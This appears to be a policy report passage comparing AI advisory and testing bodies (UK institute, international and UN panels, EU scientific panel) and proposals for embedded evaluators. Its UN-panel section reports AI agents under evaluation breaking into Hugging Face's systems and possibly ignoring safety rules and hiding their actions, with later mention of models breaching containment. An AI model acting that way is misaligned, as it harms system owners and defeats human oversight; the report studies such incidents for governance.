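### Whether the institute should have legal powers

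Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that only legislation could give the institute a right to test models. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements" but wants to help the industry develop good practice, which could later become formal standards. A reasonable argument for this approach is that a company will probably show more to a technical partner than to a regulator that might punish it. The drawback, as with the American centre, is that companies can still refuse to take part.

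A British law could require a company to submit a model before selling it in Britain, but it could not easily make an American company defy the US government.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute should depend less on early access. They propose that it support Britain's private AI-testing industry and do more research on verifying what AI developers and agents are doing. However, an institute that promotes British testing firms may become reluctant to criticise their work.

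Like the American centre, the institute can test downloadable models without asking permission. In 2026 it found that the leading downloadable models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If the companies or Washington cut off its access to closed models again, the institute could still study what AI systems can do, but it would be several months behind and could not warn anyone before a leading model was released.

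## International and European expert panels on AI

The British and American testing bodies each answer to a single government, which could close them. Three expert panels on AI have broader backing, so no national leader can dismiss them. The International AI Safety Report has advisers from 29 countries, the United Nations has a scientific panel with 40 members, and the European Union has one with 60. Of the three, only the EU's panel can start a legal process about a particular AI model.

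### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report summarises the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work. The governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 commissioned the series, and the UK's AI Security Institute supports it. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who shared the Turing Award, computing's top prize. The first edition appeared in 2025 and the second in February 2026.

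More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which states that they had full discretion over its content. Governments take part through an advisory panel. 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated one member. The panel gives only technical feedback. A government can get a mistake corrected through its nominee but cannot veto a finding.

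The contributor pages of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) list nominees from countries as politically distant as China, Israel, India, Germany and Kenya. Thirty countries had nominees in November 2025, and 29 did three months later. Nominating an adviser is a weak form of support, because it doesn't commit a government to any finding or policy. Some governments go a little further. Australia's Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), a web page since updated, summarises the new edition and names the country's adviser, Liming Zhu of the national science agency.

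The experts assess safeguards but recommend no policies, much as OTA set out options without choosing one. This makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to keep nominating advisers to the same project.

Shorter updates to the International AI Safety Report come out between its main editions. The *Second Key Update* (2025) covered technical safeguards and risk management, and came out three months before the second edition. AAP's press release, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, gives the purpose as "timely updates on AI's developments" for decision-makers who would otherwise have had to wait for the 2026 report. The updates are a sensible way to avoid OTA's problem of reporting too late.

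The report has two weaknesses that faster publication cannot fix. It summarises existing evidence, so it relies on what companies and testing bodies choose to release. It also began as a request from a summit and has no basis in treaty or statute. No single leader can end it, but it could lapse if enough governments lost interest.

### The United Nations panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a firmer basis, because the General Assembly created it by resolution on 26 August 2025. The resolution, described in the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments. The panel must write an annual report analysing existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, which is a much wider subject than the dangers of the most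 capable models.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed the panel's 40 members. He said in his *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that they came from more than 2,600 candidates reviewed by the UN's telecommunications union, its office for digital technologies and UNESCO. His list balanced regions and sexes. According to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, it included two Americans, two Germans, and nominees from Russia, Iran, Israel and Senegal. Members serve in a personal capacity until February 2029.

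UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that the United States objected to the panel's mandate as an overreach and asked for a recorded vote on the appointments. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2 on 12 February 2026. A United Nations summary of the session shows that only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Uruguay's representative, speaking for a large bloc of developing countries and China, regretted the call for a vote.

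The result was lopsided, but 72 of the Assembly's 193 members did not vote, so about 61 per cent of the membership voted for the appointments. Under the UN's design, the American government could not block any member of the panel, including the two Americans. But most of the leading AI companies are American, and the panel, which analyses existing research, cannot make them open their records.

#### What the panel had produced by December 2026

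The panel first met on 3 March and released a preliminary report on 1 July, a few days before the first Global Dialogue in Geneva. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists the report's seven subjects, which range from the science of AI and its economic effects to human rights and child safety. The panel said that governments need evidence before they act but that it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear, a problem that any adviser on AI faces. It also estimated that the complexity of the tasks AI can do was doubling every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), a Reuters story.

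Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticised the definition of AI in the panel's report. The panel had adapted earlier wording from the OECD and the EU's AI Act, and he argued that each revision made the people who design AI systems less visible. He thought the panel was trying to sound neutral but had unintentionally taken a political position. Richard Sclove made a similar complaint about OTA's neutral style. Salvaggio also quotes a passage on page 38 in which the panel blames harm mainly on "design and deployment decisions", so its members had clearly not forgotten the designers. His criticism of the definition still matters, because lawmakers are more likely to copy a definition than a passage from later in the report.

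The panel's second publication, a brief released on 21 September 2026, dealt with a single incident. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief. Bengio, who also co-chairs this panel, said researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that allow it. All three were present in this case.

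The panel gave two explanations. The simpler one is that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious one is that current training methods may give agents unintended aims, and that the agents may then disregard safety rules they understand and hide what they have done. For the first problem, the panel pointed to familiar remedies from aviation and medicine, incident reporting and layered safeguards. If the second explanation is right, those remedies may fail once agents can understand the safeguards and plan around them.

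The brief separates what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat uncertainty about one as reassuring. This approach suits a subject on which experts disagree. The press release is less careful in places. For example, it states that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", but one incident and the related research the panel reviewed are weak evidence for such a broad claim.

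Four days later the panel faced questions about its independence. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. A tie to a company's funder is more remote than working for the company or owning its shares, and the September brief was critical of OpenAI. Even so, the UN would have been in a stronger position if it had explained these ties before a journalist reported them.

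### The scientific panel under the EU's AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. The Act also provides for a scientific panel to support this work, so the Commission could not abolish the panel on its own. But the Commission selects the members, sets their number (up to 60), and appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation.

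The panel started later than the Commission had planned. The Commission took applications between June and September 2025 but did not announce the members until June 2026, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (European Commission, 2026). Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that officials would rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025 until the Commission gained its full investigative powers in August 2026. The panel had no members for the first ten months of that period.

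Its members serve renewable two-year terms, and most are academics. At least four-fifths must come from the EU or from Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, with no more than three from any one of these countries. According to the European Commission's published membership list, 11 of the 60 come from elsewhere, including two Americans and one Chinese citizen. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland as chair.

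The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) prohibits members, during their term, from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any other interest that might appear to compromise them, including their close relatives' interests, and the Commission must publish the declarations so outsiders can check them. The eight members of the US president's science council with close links to AI companies could not all have joined under these rules.

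The rules leave some room for judgement. Former company staff may join, and the regulation does not specifically ban owning shares, though members would have to declare them. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* proposed a stricter rule, under which any declared conflict would disqualify a candidate. It also noted a contradiction in the Commission's draft, which required an "absence of conflict of interest" but told officials to consider possible conflicts when they assigned tasks. The Commission removed the contradiction by dropping the stricter phrase. This loosened the rules, but a total ban on conflicts might have excluded many of the people who know how to test these models.

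The panel depends in other ways on the office it advises. The AI Office and the Commission's research centre provide its secretariat, and the panel needs the secretariat's agreement to adopt its rules of procedure. The Commission pays members for tasks the AI Office requests. Members can also start work on their own initiative, apparently without pay.

Unlike the other two panels, the European panel has a legal procedure for requesting companies' private records. The member leading a task can ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer if a third of the panel agrees. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and must give reasons if it refuses. If it approves the request, only that member and the colleagues assigned to the task may see the documents. PSAC's members, by contrast, saw secret evidence because the president gave them clearances.

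### The formal alert

The panel's most unusual power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model. According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, a page with the relevant text of the Act, the panel may do this if it suspects that the model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level, or that it belongs in the Act's category of models with systemic risk, whose developers have extra duties, such as reporting serious incidents. The law presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that put it in this category if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

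At least half the members plus one must vote for an alert, which means 31 if all 60 seats are filled. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The AI Office must then process it within two weeks of receiving all the information it asks for. The office can demand documents from the developer, test the model or ask the developer to take measures. An alert can also lead the Commission to place the model in the systemic-risk category, according to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), a guide to the law from artificialintelligenceact.eu.

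But the office can also close the alert without doing any of this. Under the Act, the Commission "may" use its powers but does not have to. The regulation requires the office to explain a refusal to request documents but not a decision to close an alert, which seems the wrong way round, since an alert is the more serious step. ICCL raised the lack of public transparency about these decisions in its comments on the draft.

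An alert therefore requires officials to consider a warning and make a decision, but not to act on the warning. Most American advisers have not been able to require even that. In June 2026 the Commerce Department could restrict Anthropic's models without having to consider its own testing centre's results.

No alert had become public by early December 2026. An unpublished alert could still exist, because the regulation requires the Commission to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except for confidential material, but does not explicitly require it to publish alerts.

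The panel has so far worked through ordinary consultation. On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting about incidents in which companies had lost control of their models. Members then contributed questions to the formal information requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could begin that month and lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of annual sales.

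This is some evidence of influence, since the panel helped decide what a regulator asked two of the leading developers. But it provides little evidence of how the alert would work, because the AI Office already knew about these incidents and was asking questions. An alert would matter more if members had found a danger that the office had missed or preferred not to pursue. Winning a majority might then be difficult, because the members have other jobs and did not meet in person until 23 November, almost six months after their appointment.

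### One scientist on all three panels

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and is a member of the EU's. Each appointment is easy to defend because he is among the most cited researchers in the field, but agreement among the three panels is weaker evidence than it would be if they had no members in common.

He also has firm views on a question that divides experts. In the statement released with the UN's preliminary report, he said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. He has the most influence on the Safety Report, where advisers nominated by governments provide some check. He shares the leadership of the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa and is one of 60 members of the European panel.

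### The comparison with the climate panel

People often compare these bodies, especially the UN's, with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Its scientists review the published research and write long reports, each with a summary for policymakers. Government delegates then approve the summary line by line. A full round of reports takes several years.

Line-by-line approval is slow and lets any delegation press for weaker wording, but governments find it harder to disown conclusions their own delegates approved. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes this kind of trade-off in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments need assessments that take account of politics, while scientists need freedom from political influence, and he argues that institutions lose their authority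 when they fail to balance the two.

Like the IPCC, the UN's AI panel has members from around the world and reviews existing research. The International AI Safety Report also reviews existing research, but governments have much less say in it, since their nominees comment on the text without approving it. The EU panel is a poor match for the IPCC because it advises one regulator on how to apply one law, sometimes to a single company's model.

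The clearest reason not to copy the climate panel's procedure is that it is too slow. If the complexity of the tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months, as the UN panel estimated, it grows three- to eightfold in a year. Even an annual report will describe systems that developers have since surpassed, and one that takes several years would be largely out of date. The UN panel released its September brief as an "advance unedited version" to have it ready for a gathering of world leaders. Delegates from 193 countries would have been very unlikely to agree on every sentence in time.

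Research on frontier AI also lacks the open evidence and settled conclusions of climate science. Governments negotiating a summary line by line could remove any warning they disliked by exploiting disagreements among the experts.

But by avoiding that negotiation, the AI panels also lose much of what makes the IPCC's summaries politically useful. No government has approved the findings of the Safety Report or the UN panel, so any government can ignore them without contradicting itself. The United States even voted against the UN panel's members. Government approval of the findings might not have changed its position, since it objected to the panel's mandate.

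## Design choices for a body that advises on AI risk

The table compares the bodies by who controlled them, what they could see and what followed when their advice was unwelcome.

| Body | Who appoints | Who pays | Legal basis | Who controls publication | Access to evidence | Response to unwelcome advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSAC, 1957–1973 | President | White House science office, from 1962 | No statute | President | Security clearances; questioned agencies and contractors | Nixon kept a report secret and later disbanded the committee |
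| OTA, 1972–1995 | Board of legislators, half from each party, hired the director | Congress | 1972 act | OTA's board, within security law | Agencies had to supply information; the board could issue subpoenas | Pentagon demanded that OTA withdraw a paper, and OTA refused; Congress ended its funding in 1995, for several reasons |
| OSTP, since 1976 | President, with Senate approval | Congress | 1976 act | President | Agencies' research programmes and budgets | No clear case; presidents bypassed the office or left the top post empty |
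| PCAST, current council | President | Energy Department, by tradition | Executive order | Open-meeting rules, with exceptions | No power to demand company records | No test yet |
| JASON, since about 1960 | Members elect new members | Agencies, one study at a time | Government contract | Mostly the sponsor | Security clearances | Sponsors withdrew in 2002 and 2019, for disputed reasons; other offices took over |
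| US testing centre, since 2023 | Commerce Department and White House | Congress | Department's decision | Commerce Department | Companies' consent, except for downloadable models | Officials halted reports on American models |
| UK AI Security Institute, since 2023 | Government department | UK government | Government's decision | Ministers, presumably | Companies' consent, except for downloadable models | Critical reports still appear; no open clash with ministers |
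| International AI Safety Report | Governments nominate advisers, who comment on the text | UK institute supports it | Request from the 2023 summit | The experts | What companies and testing bodies release | Governments can ignore it |
| UN panel, since 2026 | General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list | United Nations | Assembly resolution | The panel | Existing research | The United States opposed its mandate from the start |
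| EU scientific panel, since 2026 | European Commission | European Commission | AI Act | Law requires publication of opinions, except confidential parts | Can ask the Commission to demand documents | No public test yet |

A government designing a new advisory body has to weigh access to evidence, freedom to publish and protection from closure against one another. PSAC and JASON saw secret evidence but could publish little without permission. The experts behind the International AI Safety Report can publish whatever they conclude, but they depend on others to release evidence. OTA had legal access to evidence and considerable freedom to publish, but Congress still closed it.

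### Confidential or public advice

Advisers usually speak more frankly in private, and some need protection. Primack and von Hippel argue for openness in *Toward an Open Advisory System*, a chapter of *Advice and Dissent*, but they include two good examples that support secrecy. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission stripped the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer of his security clearance, and many scientists believed that military officials who disliked his advice wanted to destroy his influence. JASON members at Columbia University received hate mail and threatening calls about the group's work on the Vietnam War. Secrecy has another use in advice on AI, because a full account of how a model helps with a biological weapon would be useful to someone who wants one.

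But officials also use confidentiality to protect themselves. In January 1958 Eisenhower refused to give the Senate the Gaither report on American defences, saying that the Gaither committee had advised him in confidence. The committee wanted to publish the report with the military secrets removed. A PSAC panel on the safety of underground nuclear tests also recommended releasing its report. The government did not release it until three days before a 1969 test explosion in Alaska, after strong pressure from a Senate committee.

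The secrecy around current US arrangements for early access to AI models covers much more than dangerous details. Semafor pointed out that if the White House kept its framework secret, companies it had not briefed could struggle to decide whether to join. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that the public would not learn which companies the framework covered or how officials would judge their models. Publishing those facts would help an attacker very little.

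An advisory body can publish its findings, its methods and a description of what it left out while keeping its discussions and the dangerous details private. Publishing would make its advice somewhat less frank, because advisers may soften conclusions they know will become public.

### Close to the leader or at a distance

Advice that passes through several layers of a department may arrive too late or weakened. PSAC's leaders could take their doubts about missile defence to Eisenhower in person. The American testing centre had no such access in June 2026, and its results on Anthropic's model had little influence.

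An adviser close to the leader may have to defend policies they privately opposed, as DuBridge did when he defended an airliner that he had advised Nixon to stop supporting. An adviser on the leader's staff is also easy to dismiss and hard for outsiders to trust.

A legal right to be heard is a partial solution that does not make the adviser a member of the leader's team. The EU panel's formal alert requires officials to consider a warning, and Obernolte's bill would give the director of the American centre a place in White House discussions of AI policy. However, officials can hear an adviser they did not choose without taking the advice seriously, and a leader may listen more carefully to a trusted friend, as Eisenhower did to Rabi.

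### Statute or executive order

Governments can move quickly without legislation. The British institute was testing unreleased models within months of its founding. Since 2024, by contrast, Congress has considered bills to establish the American centre and passed none. A statute may also define dangerous models in terms that soon go out of date.

The case for creating an advisory body by statute is stronger for AI than it was for missiles, because a statute can compel companies to hand over models or test records. An executive order can't create that power on its own. A statute also makes a body harder to abolish, though it doesn't guarantee survival. Congress created OTA by statute and later defunded it.

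A government could set up the body by executive decision and seek legislation once its methods work. The law would set out the body's powers and its right to publish, but leave technical thresholds to rules the body can revise. Officials could curb the body's independence before the law passes, as the American centre's halted reports show.

### Industry members or none

People who build frontier models know things that outsiders would take months to learn, but they may also see the problem too narrowly. Primack and von Hippel quote Hugh Folk, who complained that members of an aviation board at the National Academy of Engineering saw aircraft noise only in terms of what the public would tolerate. AI developers on a panel might similarly ask which safeguards they can afford but not whether to release the model.

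Excluding scientists who have taken a public stand tends to bias a committee towards existing policy, though committees often do it in the belief that it is neutral. Critics of a policy have to speak out to be heard, while its supporters can stay quiet, so the exclusion mostly removes critics. An AI panel that bars people with a financial stake should therefore still admit those who have taken a public position.

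How an advisory body recruits its members also affects the outcome. A National Academy of Sciences committee found in 1972 that organisers mostly filled panels by telephoning colleagues, a "buddy system" that kept producing the same names. Primack and von Hippel suggested advertising for members in scientific magazines. The UN's panel shows that an open call can work, although the secretary-general still chose the final list.

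### One body or several

Testing AI models is expensive, and few people can do it well. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that rapid development and rising computing costs were putting pressure on outside testers while models' abilities became harder to measure. One strong laboratory may do better work than several weak ones, and with only one, companies would have to share unreleased models with fewer people.

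Several advisory bodies are harder to silence than one, and each can catch the others' mistakes. JASON survived twice because it had more than one government customer. When the British institute and Anthropic disagreed over why newer models behaved better, the public learned more than it would have from either analysis alone.

If several bodies advise on AI risk under different publication rules, officials can choose the most secretive one. Primack and von Hippel warned of this in the 1970s, when a new law requiring advisory committees to be open did not cover the National Academy of Sciences' committees. Giving every body the same publication rules would reduce the problem.

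### Findings only or recommendations too

A body that makes no recommendations is harder to accuse of making policy, so OTA treated neutrality as a way to survive. Neutrality also leaves value judgements to elected officials. But officials can easily misuse findings that come without a conclusion, and a public recommendation is harder to distort. Foster, for example, asked the O'Neill committee whether Safeguard's equipment would do its job, then cited the answer as support for deploying it.

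AI tests raise this problem because a score means little until somebody decides how high is too high. A government could set thresholds in advance and say what it will do if a model crosses one. The testers would then report the result, and ministers would have made the political choice before a company was pressing for a particular release. But experts don't agree where the thresholds should be, and an official who dislikes a result can always argue for moving one.

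### A warning 14 days before release

An invented example shows how these choices work together. On 1 March an AI company tells the government that it will release a new model on 15 March. The company's own tests suggest that the model could guide someone with little training through steps of bioweapon production that used to require a specialist. The company believes its safeguards will block requests for this kind of help. No law allows the government to stop the release, so officials have 14 days to decide whether to press the company to wait.

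#### A confidential committee

Suppose the warning goes to a committee like PSAC. The president's science adviser reads it on 2 March and calls the committee's biologists, who already have security clearances. By 5 March they have questioned the company's scientists and read the test records that the company agreed to share. They also ask the intelligence agencies whether any group is trying to build such a weapon, which a public body might not be able to find out.

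The president receives their memorandum on 8 March, when perhaps thirty people know about the danger. If the president asks the company to wait and it agrees, the system has worked quickly without giving attackers any hints.

If the president does nothing, the model comes out on 15 March and the public sees only the company's account of its risks. Congress may not know that the committee existed or that it advised a delay. The members then face the adviser's dilemma, with lives possibly at stake. They may also have missed an error in the company's tests, because they read the results but did not run the model themselves.

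#### A public assessment office

An office like OTA serves the legislature, so it learns of the warning only when an official or the company tells Congress, perhaps on 8 March. It can then demand the papers from the agency that received them. By 12 March its staff have privately briefed the senior members of both parties on the relevant committees and told them plainly how little anyone has verified.

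The office cannot finish a proper study before the release. It might publish a short note in the summer, but a full assessment with outside reviewers would take one to two years. By then the company would probably have replaced the model several times.

The public would eventually learn more from this assessment than from a confidential memorandum. The assessment could compare mandatory notice, longer waiting periods and tighter controls on ordering DNA, and both parties could use it to write a law. The office would have been most useful if it had published such a study before the warning arrived, because officials would have had their options ready on 1 March.

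#### A testing institute that can publish

The institute can use its right to publish only if it has findings to report, so this version also needs a law that requires the company to hand over the model. On 1 March the institute receives one copy with safeguards and one without. Biologists grade the answers from the copy without safeguards, while other staff try to get past the safeguards on the other copy.

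On 8 March the institute tells the company and the health and security ministries that its staff got past the model's safeguards in six hours. The company repairs them, and the institute tests the model again on 13 March. On 15 March it publishes a short summary of how long the first attack took, whether the repairs worked and what remains uncertain. Customers, legislators and foreign governments learn this on the day of the release.

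The company has known since 1 March that the summary is coming. This gives it a strong reason to fix the problem or wait, and that pressure may do more good than publishing the summary.

Two weeks is still too short for some tests. To measure how much a model helps a beginner, researchers would have to compare people who use it with people who don't, and recruiting participants could by itself take longer than that. The institute would also have to write carefully, since attackers can learn from a warning about weak safeguards which model to try.

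#### What would happen now

An American company with this problem in December 2026 could tell the Commerce Department's testing centre, if the two have an agreement. The centre could test the model but could not publish its findings while the halt on its reports lasts. The president's June order might not apply to a model whose danger is biological. The public would depend mainly on the company's own documents. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a proposal for federal rules, notes that California and New York already require developers to publish safety frameworks and accounts of their models' risks.

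All three versions of the example also start late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Apollo tests models for companies and was seeking more of this work, so it has an interest in the argument, but the argument is sound. If the company's staff had been using the model since January, the danger of theft or loss of control began then.

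### Amodei's plan for evaluators inside companies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants outside evaluators to be present throughout development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a federal law with five elements, of which two would slow AI progress and three concern evidence and oversight. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes those three in some detail.

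Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release or internal use, under a defined process meant to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Every frontier company would also have to give embedded evaluators "roughly employee-like access" to its safety work.

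In the biological weapons example, embedded evaluators might have seen the worrying result weeks before 1 March. They could also tell whether the company had left unfavourable tests out of its warning. No historical adviser had this kind of continuous access to a private company.

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) compares independent evaluators inside AI companies with the supervisors who work inside some banks. But bank supervisors answer to a public authority with legal powers, while Anthropic's current evaluators work at the company by invitation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had begun this work and would publish its risk assessments.

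According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto the METR team's conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the company can require the team to remove certain sensitive findings. Some removals are clearly necessary, but Anthropic also wants to protect commercial information, and a company is a poor judge of which of its secrets the public needs to know.

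Nobody has settled who should pay for this work either. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Their combined spending would be at least $400 million a year, about 40 times what Congress gives the American testing centre. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess, but Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a financial reason to want customers to trust the technology.

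Voluntary access also varies by company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's offer. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Amodei writes that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, since one careless company could endanger the public.

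Some people are suspicious of the plan because of Amodei's commercial position. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the September essay, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) reported an unfriendly reception outside the company. These are good reasons to examine who would benefit from each rule, but weak arguments against giving outsiders access to Anthropic's own records.

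The more serious gap is that the government might not see the evidence itself. Amodei would let companies share key sensitive information with "independent evaluators and/or regulators", so a law along these lines could leave the government relying on private evaluators' summaries. Such a law should require evaluators to report a grave danger directly to a public body, without asking the company first.

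Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but one specialist told Stanton that Trump would veto any such regulation. Massachusetts may act sooner. Its Senate has passed a bill requiring independent tests for catastrophic risk (Mendelsohn 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). The state's House left the requirement out of its version, and the two chambers have until 5 January to agree.

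### Hassabis's industry standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, instead proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Companies would pay most of the new body's costs, and its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

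At first, companies would voluntarily share models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, developers could sell a frontier model in the United States only if it passed them. The body would update its tests, perhaps every three months, and eventually write some that companies had not seen, so that developers could not train their models to pass them.

This would solve two problems the American centre has had. The body could pay for scarce specialists and computing power, and a developer could not avoid an embarrassing result by refusing the test. Thirty days would also give the testers in the biological weapons example more than twice the time they had.

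Industry funding need not make the body dependent on the companies. A compulsory fee set by the government would be safer than contributions that a company could withdraw after a bad result. Control of the board matters at least as much, and Hassabis does not say who would appoint it. The proposal also does not require the body to publish its results, so it could become a confidential committee funded by the companies.

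Fortune (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the Securities and Exchange Commission would oversee the new body. The commission is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations. But it has no particular knowledge of biological weapons or AI, so it could check the body's finances and procedures more easily than its science.

In Axios's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said the body should ideally be running before the end of the year. In early December the president's task force was still studying what to do. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public. A test that gives a company an official pass without telling everyone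 else the reasons would be an example.

### The older case for open advice

Primack and von Hippel wanted advisers' reports to be public so that other scientists could check them. They thought this would improve the advice and make it harder for officials to pack a committee or intimidate its members. They quote William Ruckelshaus, the first head of the Environmental Protection Agency, who accepted that he had to show his scientific evidence before making a final decision. He learned this after scientists criticised a leaked advisory report and his agency rejected its recommendation.

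They also proposed that Congress change the law to stop agencies from using the exemption for internal memoranda to hide advisory committees' work, and to have an independent board hear disputes over classified information. The board would have had many disputes to hear, since a Pentagon panel had estimated in 1970 that the government could cut the volume of classified scientific and technical material by perhaps 90 per cent.

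An independent board would suit AI well. It could decide whether an evaluator's finding would help an attacker or only embarrass the developer. Its members would need security clearances and technical knowledge, and they would have to rule within days for the decision to be useful.

In the 1970s, government committees on drugs and nuclear reactors closed parts of their meetings to protect companies' commercial information. Primack and von Hippel argued that the public's interest in safety was too great to allow this. The same argument applies to discussions of whether an AI model's safeguards work, though not to every detail of how the company trained it.

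Primack and von Hippel's proposals work less well where companies share evidence voluntarily. A firm that expects a committee to publish its records may stop supplying evidence. They acknowledged that the disclosure laws did not cover research done under contract outside the government. Most of the evidence about AI is privately held, so open advice depends on a separate law that gives the advisers access.

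### How far the history applies

The cases are too few to isolate the effect of any one feature. Even with only two options for each of the six choices above, there would be 64 possible designs, and the table has only ten bodies. PSAC and OTA differed in most of these features, and they also served different branches of government, mostly in different decades. Nobody can show from their histories alone that a statute would have saved PSAC or that more enthusiastic allies would have saved OTA.

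Famous failures are also overrepresented in the historical record, and most advisory committees never appear in it. Much of the evidence on PSAC comes from people with a stake in the argument, including Garwin, Primack and von Hippel.

The cases are therefore useful as evidence of what the rules allow, but they cannot show how often officials misuse confidential advice. Nixon could end PSAC without a vote, and DuBridge could misdescribe a report that Congress had not seen. A government can close such loopholes without knowing how often officials will use them. But openness makes advice somewhat less frank and may reduce advisers' access, so the frequency of abuse still matters in deciding how open advice should be.

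The hardest objection to copying PSAC is that AI companies pay for their own research and keep the results. In 1969 the government was paying for both the missile defence and the airliner, so officials could give advisers the records and a clearance to read them. An AI advisory body with brilliant members and the president's full attention could still see little except what the companies chose to send.

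Like AI developers, pesticide makers, drug companies and reactor builders held evidence that the government needed. The government could demand safety data on a new drug or reactor because the company needed government permission to go ahead. American law requires no such permission to release an AI model. The closest current equivalents are the European Commission's power to demand documents and the proposals by Amodei and Hassabis to let a public authority or a standards body block a release.

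The history of US science advice is therefore a good guide to how governments treat their advisers, but it tells us much less about how advisers can get accurate information from a company.
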